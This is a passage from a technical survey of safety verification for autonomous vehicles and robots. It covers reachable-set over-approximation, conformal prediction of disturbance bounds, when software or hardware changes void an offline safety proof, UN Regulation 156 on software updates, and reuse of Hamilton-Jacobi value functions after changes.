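This growth can make a stable controller look unstable. Suppose each step turns the state by 45° and brings it 10 per cent closer to the origin. After eight steps the true set has shrunk to 43 per cent of its original width, but the box has grown to 6.9 times its original width. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) gives the general rule for linear systems. If the matrix A describes one step, the true states settle down when the spectral radius of A, its long-run growth factor, is below 1. The width of the boxes depends on |A|, which is A with its minus signs removed, and the boxes keep growing if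 the spectral radius of |A| is above 1.

According to *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), repeated boxing adds no width if removing the minus signs from the matrices for successive steps before multiplying them gives the same result as removing them afterwards. The car under steady braking meets this condition. A higher speed always reduces the gap, and the gap does not affect the speed, so no effects cancel out. The car's rectangle is exactly as wide and as high as the true set, although some of its corners are states the car cannot reach. If the controller adjusts the braking to the gap, gap and speed can oscillate, and the wrapping effect can return.

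The usual remedy is to store the set in a shape that can turn with the states. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) describes a method by Lohner that uses a parallelogram, which is a box in different coordinates. If those coordinates turn with the states, the square stays a square. Turning the generators of the zonotopes from the previous section has the same effect.

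Splitting the input set also tightens the bounds. In an example by Wei and Liu, a small network takes inputs between −5 and 3, and its output must stay between −2 and 12. Interval arithmetic bounds the output between 0 and 13, so the check is inconclusive. Splitting the inputs at −1 gives bounds of 2 to 10 and 0 to 5 for the two halves, which proves the property.

An inflated set can make an online checker reject a safe trajectory, so knowing the cause of a rejection is useful. If engineers can find a particular disturbance in D that drives the model into F, the checker will still reject the trajectory after a tighter computation. They have to change the controller or the plan, or show that D is larger than it needs to be.

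### Estimating the disturbance set from data

Althoff and Dolan took some of their limits for sensor noise from the manufacturer's data. They used three standard deviations, which contain 99.7 per cent of the errors if the errors are normally distributed. But their lane change lasted 7.5 s, and if a sensor took an independent measurement every hundredth of a second, all 750 of its errors would stay within the limits in only about 13 per cent of runs.

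For disturbances such as damaged tarmac, one proposal is to start with a box and enlarge it whenever a test drive produces a value outside it. The box can only grow, so a single bad pothole can make every later answer more conservative. Test drives can't prove that the box is complete, however many there are. But if all the drives take place under the same conditions, each is equally likely to produce the largest value of a given disturbance. After 99 drives, the chance that the hundredth produces a larger value than all the others is therefore at most 1 in 100.

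Engineers can estimate the behaviour of other vehicles in a similar way. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) models a ship as a moving point and requires the limits on its motion to be loose enough that the model's reachable sets enclose the behaviour of real vessels. Because the limits must suit every ship that the model represents, the sets are larger than necessary for a slow, steady ship.

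*Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) predicts another car's positions from an estimate of the control inputs its driver is using, rather than from every input the car permits. If the estimated maximum acceleration is 2 m/s² rather than 7 m/s², the radius of the predicted set after three seconds falls from 31.5 m to 9 m. The smaller set may open a gap large enough to merge into, but a driver who suddenly brakes harder than the estimate will leave the set.

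### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

A worst-case guarantee for the braking car has to allow for a disturbance that weakens the brakes by 1 m/s² throughout the stop. If the disturbance instead took a new random value between −1 and 1 m/s² every tenth of a second, most of its effects would cancel out. The stopping distance from 20 m/s would then exceed about 26.3 m in only one stop in a thousand. The distance is 28.6 m in the worst case and 25 m without a disturbance.

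The 2.3 m reduction assumes that the values are independent. Worn brakes are as weak at the end of a stop as at the beginning, so their effects add up exactly as in the worst case. A probabilistic guarantee can allow shorter distances than a worst-case one, but it requires knowing how the disturbance behaves over time as well as how large it can get.

Althoff and Dolan also allow for probabilistic guarantees. If engineers choose bounds that contain the real values with a probability of, say, 99.999 per cent, the verification shows safety only with a probability that depends on those bounds.

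In *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2019) let the user choose the level of confidence. They worked with a small electric car that could locate itself to within 20 cm. From the uncertain position they formed three nested starting sets and computed a reachable set for each. The larger reachable sets are more likely to contain the car's real path, but they also overlap a pedestrian's predicted path more often, which can make the car brake needlessly.

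Looking 3 s ahead, the reachable set computed from the smallest starting set contained the car's real position at 95.8 per cent of the time steps tested, and the one from the middle starting set did so at 98.2 per cent. At 5 s, the figures for the smallest, middle and largest starting sets were 92.1, 94.9 and 96.9 per cent, so even the reachable set from the largest failed to contain the car's position at about one step in 32. One likely reason is that Du and colleagues learned from sample trajectories how quickly neighbouring paths diverge, so their sets are not guaranteed to be over-approximations. They also tested only cases in which the software had correctly predicted where the pedestrian was going.

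### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a bound on the next error, with a stated probability and without a model of what causes the errors. Suppose engineers have recorded K errors, R₁ to R_K, and the next error will be R₀. Lindemann and colleagues give the coverage statement as

Prob(R₀ ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the failure probability the engineers accept. To find C, they sort the recorded errors and take the pth smallest, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

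For the braking car, the error could be how far a stop exceeds the 25 m that the model predicts without a disturbance. With 99 recorded stops and δ = 0.05, p is 95, so C is the fifth-largest error. If C is 1.2 m, the next stop has at least a 95 per cent probability of taking at most 26.2 m.

The proof assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted, and in 95 of them it is no larger than C. Errors from independent stops under the same conditions are exchangeable. If the errors vary continuously, the probability that the new error is no larger than C is also at most 1 − δ + 1/(K + 1), which is 96 per cent here, so the method is hardly more conservative than the engineers required.

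Higher confidence requires more data. With 99 stops and δ = 0.01, C is the largest error on record. With δ = 0.001, p would be 100, but there are only 99 errors, so there is no finite bound. A finite bound at that confidence needs at least 999 stops, and one at 99.999 per cent confidence needs at least 99,999.

The probability is also an average over all conditions. If one stop in twenty happens on ice, the bound may fail on ice every time and still hold for 95 per cent of stops. I think this is the most important difference from a worst-case proof, because rare conditions have little effect on an average but are often the dangerous ones.

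The guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of recordings, and the engineers may have collected an unlucky set. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) use a stricter version of the method that limits this risk. With 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the ordinary method takes the 951st-smallest error. If the engineers accept only a 1 per cent chance of being misled by their data, the stricter version takes the 998th-smallest, which is the third largest.

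To cover a whole movement rather than one instant, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues record the largest distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions during each crossing. The resulting C is the radius of a tube around the predicted path. The pedestrian stays inside the tube for the entire crossing with the stated probability, and the car plans around the tube. This avoids the problem with the 750 sensor readings, because the probability already applies to the complete run.

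### A calibrated disturbance set in practice

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses conformal prediction to choose the size of a disturbance set. In the simulation, a car drives at 1 m/s and has to steer around a circular obstacle while a disturbance changes its velocity by up to 0.3 m/s along each axis. The controller receives only images and relies on a world model, a neural network trained to predict the results of each action.

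Seo and Bajcsy measured the world model's errors in 1,000 recorded runs and made the set large enough to have at least a 99 per cent probability of containing every transition in a new run. They also penalised predictions unlike anything in the training data, because otherwise the worst case could be physically impossible. They then trained a safety filter against the worst disturbance in the set and compared the states it classified as unsafe with the true unsafe states, which they could compute on a grid for this simple car.

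| How the filter treats uncertainty | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe | Test runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the average prediction | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Averages the worst 5% of predictions | 8.7% | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| Uses the worst of ten random predictions | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
| Uses the worst case in the calibrated set | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

Without a filter, half of the 1,000 test runs would have ended in a collision under the worst disturbance. The filter that took the worst of ten predictions missed the fewest unsafe states but wrongly rejected about one safe state in six. The calibrated filter wrongly rejected far fewer safe states and still had the lowest failure rate. On a real robot arm, it reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

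These results show that a well-chosen disturbance set can make a filter both safer and less cautious. The 6.6 per cent rate of missed unsafe states shows that the filter does not have a 99 per cent guarantee of safety. The conformal guarantee covers only the size of the disturbance set. Seo and Bajcsy used trained networks to approximate the worst disturbance in the set and the best response to it, and these approximations have no guarantee.

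### When the new data differ from the old

Exchangeability fails if conditions change after the engineers collect their data. For example, bounds computed from stops on dry roads give little information about stops on wet roads. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write that the guarantees no longer hold once such a distribution shift occurs.

Engineers can enlarge the bound in advance if they assume a limit on how far the distribution may shift. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most 3 percentage points between the old conditions and the new ones. A bound that holds with 98 per cent probability in the old conditions then holds with at least 95 per cent in the new. With 99 recorded stops, C becomes the second-largest error instead of the fifth-largest. If the probabilities may differ by 5 points or more, no finite bound can guarantee 95 per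 cent, because the shifted probability could fall on arbitrarily large errors.

Rahaman and colleagues try to keep this enlargement small by measuring the change. As the car drives, it observes a quantity such as traffic density, and a generative model produces artificial recordings for the observed value. The car computes its bound from these recordings and adds a margin for the difference between artificial and real behaviour. In simulations, this method led to fewer safety violations than a bound from a single fixed data set. Its guarantee depends on an assumed limit on the generative model's error. Rahaman and colleagues point out that methods that instead adjust the bound after each error give the desired probability only on average over time, not at each moment.

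The car can also cause the shift itself. Pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car behave differently when the car speeds up, so recordings made under the old plan are no longer exchangeable with data from the new one. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift. Calibration can also cause it. Engineers measure how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths, find that the safety margin is larger than necessary and reduce it. The car then drives closer or faster, the pedestrians react, and the measured margin no longer applies. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for groups of agents that adjust their margins to one another.

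Because changing the car's plan can change how pedestrians move, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the plan in stages. Engineers begin with a margin that is certainly large enough, such as 2 m, and record how pedestrians behave. Suppose the data support a margin of 1.2 m under the current plan, and the next plan changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s². If each 1 m/s² of change can move a pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 m, the new plan needs an extra 0.2 m, or 1.4 m in total. The engineers then collect new recordings under the new plan and repeat the calculation.

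The figure of 0.5 m cannot come from the old recordings, since they contain no reactions to the new plan. It is a worst-case assumption about how strongly people respond to a car, but a small change in the car's speed may make a pedestrian wait instead of crossing and so change their position by several metres.

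## When does a change in the model or the specification void an offline proof?

An offline proof, like bounds calibrated on old data, can fail when conditions change. Engineers may also change the system on purpose, by fitting different brakes, retraining a network or sending the car onto new roads. Only some of these changes void the proof.

### The carry-over rule

An offline proof applies to one controller, one model f, one disturbance set D, one starting set X₀ and one specification, here the set F of failure states. The first four determine the system's possible behaviours, which are all the complete runs it could perform. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues define proving such a specification as checking that it holds in every reachable state.

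A rule for changed systems follows from this definition. The old proof still applies if

1. every behaviour of the new system was already possible in the old model, and
2. the new specification forbids nothing that the old one allowed.

The proof still applies because, by the first condition, every run of the new system is also a run of the old model. The proof shows that no run of the old model enters a state that the old specification forbids. By the second condition, those states include every state that the new specification forbids, so the new system is safe too.

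If a change breaks one of the conditions the old proof depends on, the new system may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows it. Somebody also has to establish that the conditions hold after a change, which can be as easy as comparing two intervals.

### Five changes to the braking car

As before, the car travels at 20 m/s, its controller can command braking of 8 m/s², and the disturbance changes this by at most 1 m/s². The actual braking is between 7 and 9 m/s², so the car needs at most 28.6 m to stop.

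A smaller disturbance set does not void the proof. Suppose better brake hydraulics keep the braking error below 0.5 m/s². The real braking is then between 7.5 and 8.5 m/s², which lies inside the range the proof already covers. A new calculation could reduce the required distance to 26.7 m, but it isn't needed for safety.

A new obstacle adds states to F, which breaks the second condition. If a van parks 10 m in front of the original obstacle, a car that was safe with a gap of 30 m now has only 20 m and will hit the van. The engineers need a new proof unless the car cannot reach the new obstacle. If they kept the reachable sets from the old proof, they can check whether these sets miss the obstacle without recomputing the car's motion. This check assumes that the controller does not react to the obstacle. If it swerves or brakes in response, it produces new behaviours, so the first condition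 may fail as well. Removing an obstacle also leaves the proof valid only if the controller does not respond with new behaviour, such as speeding up.

If full braking falls to 7 m/s², the real value can be as low as 6 m/s², which the old model excluded. The proof is void, and its conclusion is now false, because the car needs up to 33.3 m to stop and with a gap of 30 m could hit the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. But if full braking falls only to 7.5 m/s² and the error is at most 0.5 m/s², the real braking stays between 7 and 8 m/s² and the proof still holds. The symbolic theorem does not fix the braking strength, so it holds in both cases, and the engineers only have to put the new value into the controller's rule.

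Retraining a network can change its command in any state, so a proof about the old network normally has to be repeated. One exception is a proof that used only the range of commands the network can give in each set of states. In the earlier example, the tool found that the network brakes at 6 to 8 m/s² whenever the gap is 40 to 41 m and the speed is 19.5 to 20 m/s. If the new network also stays within the recorded range for every such set in the proof, the old reachable sets still contain every state the car can reach. A proof also remains valid after retraining if it concerns only a safety filter that accepts commands from any planner.

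Whether a heavier load voids the proof depends on what limits the braking. If the brakes can exert only a fixed force, raising the car's mass from 1,500 to 1,800 kg reduces full braking from 8 to 6.7 m/s². With the old disturbance, the car then needs up to 35.3 m to stop, and the engineers need a new proof. If the tyres limit the braking, their grip grows roughly in proportion to the weight on them, so the braking hardly changes and the old range may still contain it. A proof that already covered all masses up to 1,800 kg would remain valid in both cases.

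These cases show that not every change to the model or the specification requires a new proof. Bajcsy's lecture slides, *Updating Safety Online*, come close to claiming that every change does. They list the failure set, the disturbance model and the dynamics as inputs to an offline analysis, and call for adapting the safe set and the safety controller when the robot meets new constraints or its dynamics change.

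This is a sensible default, but the lecture's main example, the navigation framework that treats all unseen space as an obstacle, is an exception. Bajcsy notes that its guarantee assumes a static environment and perfect perception within the field of view. Under these assumptions, a new observation can remove failure states but never add any, so every safe set the robot has computed remains valid.

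A change that looks like an improvement can also break the rule. If full braking rises to 9 m/s², the real value may reach 10 m/s², which is outside the range in the old model. We can repair the proof for the braking car by adding that harder braking only makes it stop sooner and that the only obstacle is in front of it, but there is no such simple argument for a car in a bend.

### One car on surfaces with different grip

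A tyre's grip changes with the weather and the road surface, often without warning. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, studied what happens when grip differs from the value assumed in a safety certificate. They describe grip by the friction coefficient, the largest force a tyre can exert along the road divided by the load it carries.

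The certificate is a neural network that approximates the Hamilton-Jacobi value function for a car with eight state variables. The car fails if its centre of gravity leaves the track. At each step, a safety filter considers 129 possible commands, rejects those that would make the predicted value too low, and applies the remaining command closest to the driver's. If none remain, it applies a recovery action learned together with the certificate.

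In simulation, Sahin and colleagues used a controller they had deliberately tuned badly. Without a filter, it left the track in every trial. They trained one certificate only for a friction coefficient of 0.92. Another takes the shape of the track ahead and the friction coefficient as inputs, so the filter can use the safe set for the current surface. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the car left the track, out of 30 for each result.

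| Real friction coefficient | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for 0.92, tracks used in training | 100% | 100% | 0% | 33% | 57% | 53% |
| Certificate for 0.92, new tracks | 100% | 100% | 0% | 43% | 53% | 53% |
| Friction as an input, tracks used in training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Friction as an input, new tracks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

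The failures at 0.4 and 0.6 are expected under the carry-over rule, because tyres on a slippery surface cannot produce the forces that the certificate for 0.92 relies on.

Taking friction as an input works like treating the environment as a variable in a proof. It reduced performance only slightly. On the training tracks, the filter intervened 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points more often than filters with a separate certificate for each friction value, and the car was 0.7 to 2 per cent slower. Its average speed ranged from 5.8 m/s on the most slippery surface to 19.0 m/s on the one with the most grip, so the certificate did not simply make the car drive slowly on every surface. The zeros in the table are limited evidence, because 30 trials without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10 per cent.

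The filter also has to receive the right friction value. Sahin and colleagues tested 81 combinations of real and assumed friction between 0.52 and 1.32. When the two matched, the car never left the track, and errors of about 0.1 were harmless. When the real value was 0.92, 40 per cent of trials failed if the assumed value was 0.2 too low, and 43 per cent failed if it was 0.2 too high. With an error of 0.3 in either direction, about 90 per cent failed.

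If the filter overestimates grip, it treats the car as recoverable when it is not, and intervenes too late. Underestimating grip is safe for the braking car, but not always on a track, which has an edge on each side. Sahin and colleagues explain that the filter then issues cautious commands that can themselves take the car off the track.

This is probably because the filter predicts each command's effect using the assumed grip. If the tyres grip better, a large steering angle can turn the car more sharply than predicted and take it across the inside edge. The old model did not include this sharper turn, so the first condition of the carry-over rule fails too. Choosing the most pessimistic value of a parameter is therefore safe only if the engineers can show that every better value leads to a safer outcome.

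On slippery surfaces, overestimating friction is more dangerous than underestimating it. When the real friction coefficient was 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to failures in 73 per cent of trials, while assuming 0.52 led to failures in 17 per cent. Sahin and colleagues also tested a filter that takes the lowest certificate value over a band of 10 per cent around the assumed friction. The filter had no failures when the assumed value was right, but on new tracks with a friction coefficient of 0.6 it reduced the average speed from 8.9 to 8.2 m/s.

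### The tests with a real car

Sahin and colleagues then put the filter in a full-size electric car on a closed test area and told a professional driver to try to leave the marked course. The car stayed within the course in every session, at speeds up to 20.8 m/s and accelerations close to 1 g. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time, and near the edge of the safe set it often steered against the driver.

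The real friction coefficient was about 0.92, but the car also stayed on the course when the filter assumed 0.80, 0.85 or 1.00. On the real car, the researchers tried only values that were harmless in simulation, where failures began at 0.72 and 1.12. They drove only on dry surfaces, so the tests do not show what happens when rain suddenly reduces the grip.

In another test, an automated racing controller drove ten laps with each certificate. On an oval course, the average lap took 18.08 s with a certificate not trained on the course, 18.43 s with one trained on it, and 17.85 s with a third adapted using data from the site. On a bean-shaped course, average lap times with the trained and untrained certificates differed by only 0.08 s. Changing the track alters the failure states, but here the certificate could account for this change because it took the track boundaries as an input.

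The real car's measured accelerations also differed from the model's predictions by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions. A proof based on this model would not have covered the drives, even though all of them ended safely.

Sahin and colleagues had no offline proof that a change could void. They call the network an "uncertified certificate" and report how often the car stayed on the track, without guaranteeing that it will. Their specification is also fairly narrow. It does not cover rollover and concerns only the car's centre of gravity, so the car can count as safe with two wheels over the edge.

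### A highway planner that keeps changing

A car's software can change much more often than its brakes. König and colleagues, from the suppliers Bosch and Cariad and the research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, followed a highway planner that decides when the car should change lanes through repeated updates during development. They analysed a part of the planner with more than 1,000 lines of code.

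The carry-over rule is of little use for such updates. A deterministic planner makes exactly one decision in each situation, so any edit that changes a decision in a reachable situation creates a behaviour that the old version did not have. Even a bug fix does this, because it is meant to change what the planner does. The proof carries over automatically only when an edit leaves every decision unchanged, as renaming a variable does.

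König and colleagues therefore made the check repeatable. Their program translates each new version of the code into a model and combines it with a model of a three-lane highway. Every second, each of the other cars may brake, accelerate or start changing lanes, as long as the planner's car could still avoid a crash by staying in its lane and braking at once. A model checker then searches all the resulting situations for any in which the planner's car hits a vehicle in front.

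The search found two serious faults. In one, the planner tracks only the nearest car ahead. When that car leaves the lane, the planner accelerates even though a car farther ahead is braking hard. In the other, the planner selects a move into the middle lane and waits two seconds, and its car then collides with one that has moved there from the far lane. The researchers reproduced both crashes in a simulator with the complete driving software. They also built a simplified planner with the same faults, corrected it and proved that the corrected version never causes such a crash in the model.

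Repeating the check takes time. A bounded search covers only a limited number of steps, so it can find a crash, but proving that none exists requires an unbounded search. The table gives average running times for the real planner.

| Other cars on the highway | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 min or less | 30 s |
| 2 | about 1 min or less | 1 to 7 h |
| 3 | about 2 min | 16.6 h |
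| 4 | about 2 min | 5.7 days |
| 5 | about 5 min | not listed |
| 10 | 19.6 min | not listed |

The development team was willing to wait about two minutes after each code change, four hours overnight, and five days or more before a release. An unbounded search with one other car is fast enough to run after every change. With two, it sometimes finishes overnight, and with four, it is practical only before a release.

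Proofs may take longer than these figures. All the timed searches were expected to end by finding a crash, and the averages leave out searches that the team had to abort. With three or four cars, some searches ran for days or weeks without finishing. The figure for four cars comes from a single run. Small changes to the planner or the highway model could also double or triple the search time, so a check that took 5.7 days for one version might take more than two weeks for the next.

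The team did not have to rebuild the model by hand after each update. Developers connected the planner to the highway model by labeling variables in the planner's code, and they could usually adjust these labels themselves. However, if the planner needs information missing from the highway model, an expert has to extend that model, which takes considerable effort.

König and colleagues are cautious about what a successful proof would mean for a real car. The highway model assumes perfect sensors and advances in one-second steps, and they have not established how well it represents real traffic. For now, they use the method mainly to find faults earlier than test drives would.

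### Approval after a software update

Regulators have to decide when an update invalidates an earlier approval. UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to have a process for assessing and recording whether each update affects any approved system, changes a parameter used in the approval, or adds or alters a function (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2021, in Spanish; Glama, *UN Regulation No. 156*, in English). Manufacturers also have to consider the update's effect on other systems that the vehicle needs for safe operation.

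One of the questions in this assessment is whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". This is similar to the first condition of the carry-over rule but harder to answer for tests. The behaviours a proof covers are stated exactly, whereas test results cover only the tested cases unless someone argues that the untested ones are similar. The regulation requires manufacturers to confirm that each update has passed verification and validation, but does not require a mathematical proof.

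If a software change leads to an extended or new approval, the manufacturer must also update the software's identification number, provided the vehicle type uses such numbers. The amendments in the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) are binding from 4 June 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes them as an update to the rules on these numbers. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types in the EU since July 2024. Since July 2026 it has also applied to new complete vehicles if the manufacturer updates their approved characteristics after registration.

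A software update may void a proof even if it needs no new regulatory approval. ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024), which explains India's standard for software updates, allows a manufacturer to fix bugs without contacting the approval authority, as long as it documents the changes and installs them safely and securely. If an update may affect compliance, the manufacturer has to ask for an extension or a new certification. A correction to a lane-change rule that doesn't affect compliance might therefore need no new approval but still void a proof about the planner, because the corrected planner makes decisions the old one never made.

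## How much of a proof can be reused after a change?

When a change voids a proof, some of the work behind it can still be reused. This saves little for the braking car, because engineers only have to put a new number into the formula. But a value function may take hours to compute, and a verifier may have to split a network's input set into hundreds of pieces before its proof succeeds. After a small change, most of those results are still nearly right, so engineers can start the new computation from them. Alternatively, they can compute answers for many conditions before deployment.

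### Starting from the old value function

A Hamilton-Jacobi solver normally sets V equal to ℓ, the distance to the failure set, and then repeats the update

V_new = min{ ℓ, V + Δ·H }

until V stops changing. Here Δ is a short time step and H is the highest rate of change of V that the controller can guarantee. Warm-starting means beginning with the old value function instead of ℓ.

Suppose the disturbance bound D for the braking car rises from 1 to 2 m/s². Under the new bound, the old value function, g − v²/14, gives H = −v/7 instead of zero, so the solver lowers V until it reaches the new solution, g − v²/12. At 20 m/s, this adds 4.8 m to the old braking distance of 28.6 m, whereas a solver that starts from V = g has to add all 33.3 m.

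Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues proved in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) that a finished computation never gives a state a safer value than the standard computation does, whatever function it starts from. The result may therefore be too cautious, but it is not unsafe. If the starting function is nowhere below the new solution, the two results are identical apart from numerical error. An old value function meets this condition when the failure set or the disturbance set has grown, or when the controls have become weaker, and these are the changes that usually void a proof.

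After the opposite kind of change, such as the removal of an obstacle, the old function is too low and the solver has to raise it. In practice it usually reaches the right answer, but it can get stuck because H is zero wherever V is flat. In one artificial example, the starting function had the wrong slope everywhere, and the solver rated every state as unsafe. If the solver starts from the actual value function from before the change, at worst it returns the old, more cautious answer.

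Herbert and colleagues timed both kinds of change on a system with two state variables and on a quadcopter model with ten. The quadcopter model splits exactly into two parts with four variables each and one with two.

| Change | From scratch | Warm start | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, larger failure set | 6.4 s | 6.0 s | exact |
| Two variables, smaller failure set | 6.0 s | 9.3 s | exact or conservative |
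| Two variables, larger disturbance | 21.4 s | 7.7 s | exact |
| Two variables, smaller disturbance | 6.0 s | 11.7 s | exact or conservative |
| Quadcopter, heavier and in more wind | 3.65 h | 2.8 h | exact |
| Quadcopter, lighter and in less wind | 0.68 h | 0.67 h | exact or conservative |

Warm-starting took longer than starting from scratch in two of the cases where the old function was too low. In those cases, though, the robot can use every intermediate result, because each one is conservative. When the quadcopter became 5 per cent heavier and the limit on horizontal wind rose by half, warm-starting saved less than an hour and still took 2.8 hours, which is longer than most quadcopters can fly.

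Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) brought the time down to minutes in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. Their simulated quadcopter, also with ten state variables, measures the wind as it flies and estimates new limits for it. On a 2015 laptop, updating the safe set took 3.1 hours from scratch, 22 minutes with a warm start, and 2 minutes when the program solved the problem on a coarse grid and started the fine-grid computation from that result. Because the wind limits are statistical estimates, the new safe set holds only with high probability, even if the computation is exact.

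### Updating the safe set while the robot moves

Whether a robot can safely wait for an updated safe set depends on the change. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* treats unseen space as an obstacle, so old safe sets stay valid and a slow update only restricts the robot for longer than necessary.

The framework also avoids recomputing the whole grid. It resets V to ℓ only where the sensors have just found free space and keeps the old values everywhere else. It then works from a list of points to update, which starts with the reset points and their neighbours. When a point's value changes, the framework adds that point's neighbours to the list, and it drops points whose values have settled.

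In simulations of a vehicle with three state variables and a path planner based on random sampling, an update with a camera took an average of 45.7 s from scratch, 26.3 s with a warm start and 0.6 s with local updates. With a laser scanner, the times were 21.1, 6.1 and 1.1 s. Local updates wrongly marked about 0.5 per cent of states as unsafe with the camera and 0.3 per cent with the scanner. The program ran in MATLAB without parallel processing, and Weekly and Bayen's graphics-processor solver can now recompute a whole three-variable grid in less time than these local updates took. Local updates are therefore most useful on robots that lack a graphics processor or have more than three state variables.

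New obstacles are more dangerous, because the old value function may rate states as safe when they no longer are. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, update the function continuously while the robot drives, and the safety filter always uses the latest version. After a change for the worse, the ordinary update may temporarily add unsafe states to the supposedly safe set. One version of their method therefore switches to the update

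V_new = V + Δ·min{ 0, H },

which can only lower V. The set of states wrongly rated as safe then never grows from one step to the next. Once V has settled, the program returns to the ordinary update to recover safe states that it excluded unnecessarily.

A faster variant, HJ-Patch, uses only the lowering update. It updates grid points near the edge of the safe set and skips those whose values have stopped falling. HJ-Patch cannot enlarge the safe set, so it works best on a value function that is nearly right but overestimates safety in a few places.

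Tonkens and colleagues point out that a safer value function does not guarantee a safe robot, because the change may already have put the robot in an unsafe state. If the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s when a van pulls out and stops 25 m ahead, the car may need 28.6 m to stop, and updating the value function cannot shorten that distance.

The tests used a simulated wheeled robot that discovered obstacles as it drove. The filter acted 50 times a second, but the value function was updated only one to three times a second. A car at 20 m/s would travel 7 to 20 m between such updates. HJ-Patch kept the robot safe in 9 of 10 runs on an ordinary processor. A delay in passing two updates to the filter may explain the one failure. Recomputing the value function from scratch was too slow, and the robot crashed. It also crashed when the filter combined separate safety functions for each obstacle,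 because the action that avoids one obstacle may steer the robot into another.

### Computing a family of certificates in advance

If engineers know what may change, they can do the expensive computation before deployment. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, treat each changeable quantity β as an extra state variable that stays constant:

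x' = f(x, u, d), β' = 0,

where β may set the limits on u and d or the size and position of an obstacle. The value function V(x, t; β) then satisfies

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, t; β), ℓ(x; β) − V(x, t; β) } = 0, with V(x, T; β) = ℓ(x; β).

Because β' is zero, the slope of V with respect to β does not appear in H, and for each value of β this is the ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi equation. For the braking car with D as the parameter and an unlimited horizon, the solution is

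V(g, v; D) = g − v²/(2(8 − D)).

When the wind or the brakes change, the controller inserts the new D and has its answer at once.

On a grid, however, each parameter multiplies the number of points just as a real state variable does. Adding D to the car's grid would raise the number of points from 10,201 to 1.03 million. Borquez and colleagues therefore approximate V with a neural network, using the DeepReach method.

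| Problem | State variables | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle evades another | 3 | 1: how fast the evading vehicle can turn |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 1: position of the landing pad |
| Three vehicles avoid collisions | 9 | 3: minimum distances between vehicles |

Training for the first problem took 75 minutes, only slightly longer than training for a fixed turning limit. In the test, the evading vehicle's engine partly fails, which halves its turning rate. A controller that keeps using the old certificate reacts too late and crashes, while one that inserts the new limit starts evading at once and narrowly escapes. But the failure has already put the vehicle inside the new backward reachable tube, so it escapes only because the engine recovers in time.

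The condition β' = 0 also limits the guarantee, because each member of the family is proved valid only for a parameter that keeps its current value. With D at 1 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m is safe by 1.4 m. If D rises to 2 m/s² a moment later, the car needs up to 33.3 m to stop. To cover such a rise, engineers have to use the largest D that may occur during the manoeuvre, or let the disturbance change β within stated limits. Either choice makes the certificate more conservative.

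The method fails if the parameters cannot represent the change. Suppose the car's certificate takes only D as an input and the brakes start to respond 0.3 s late. At 20 m/s the car then needs another 6 m to stop, but the certificate still returns the old answer. Engineers cannot fix this by choosing a larger D. At low speed, the delay accounts for almost the whole stopping distance, so no D below 8 m/s² is large enough at every speed. A larger D can, however, represent a loss of braking strength. If full braking falls from 8 to 6 m/s² and D is 1 m/s², setting D to 3 m/s² gives the correct stopping distance from 20 m/s, 40 m, provided that the family includes that value.

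Borquez and colleagues leave changes that cannot be expressed as parameters to future work, and they give no formal guarantee for the learned sets. Sahin and colleagues' friction certificate also lacks a formal guarantee, although it performed well on 11 tracks not used in training. The filter's intervention rate on those tracks was within 1.2 percentage points of the rate with certificates trained for each track.

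### Certificates that take the surroundings as input

Because a few parameters cannot describe a cluttered room, several recent methods give the network sensor data or a map of the obstacles and train it on many layouts.

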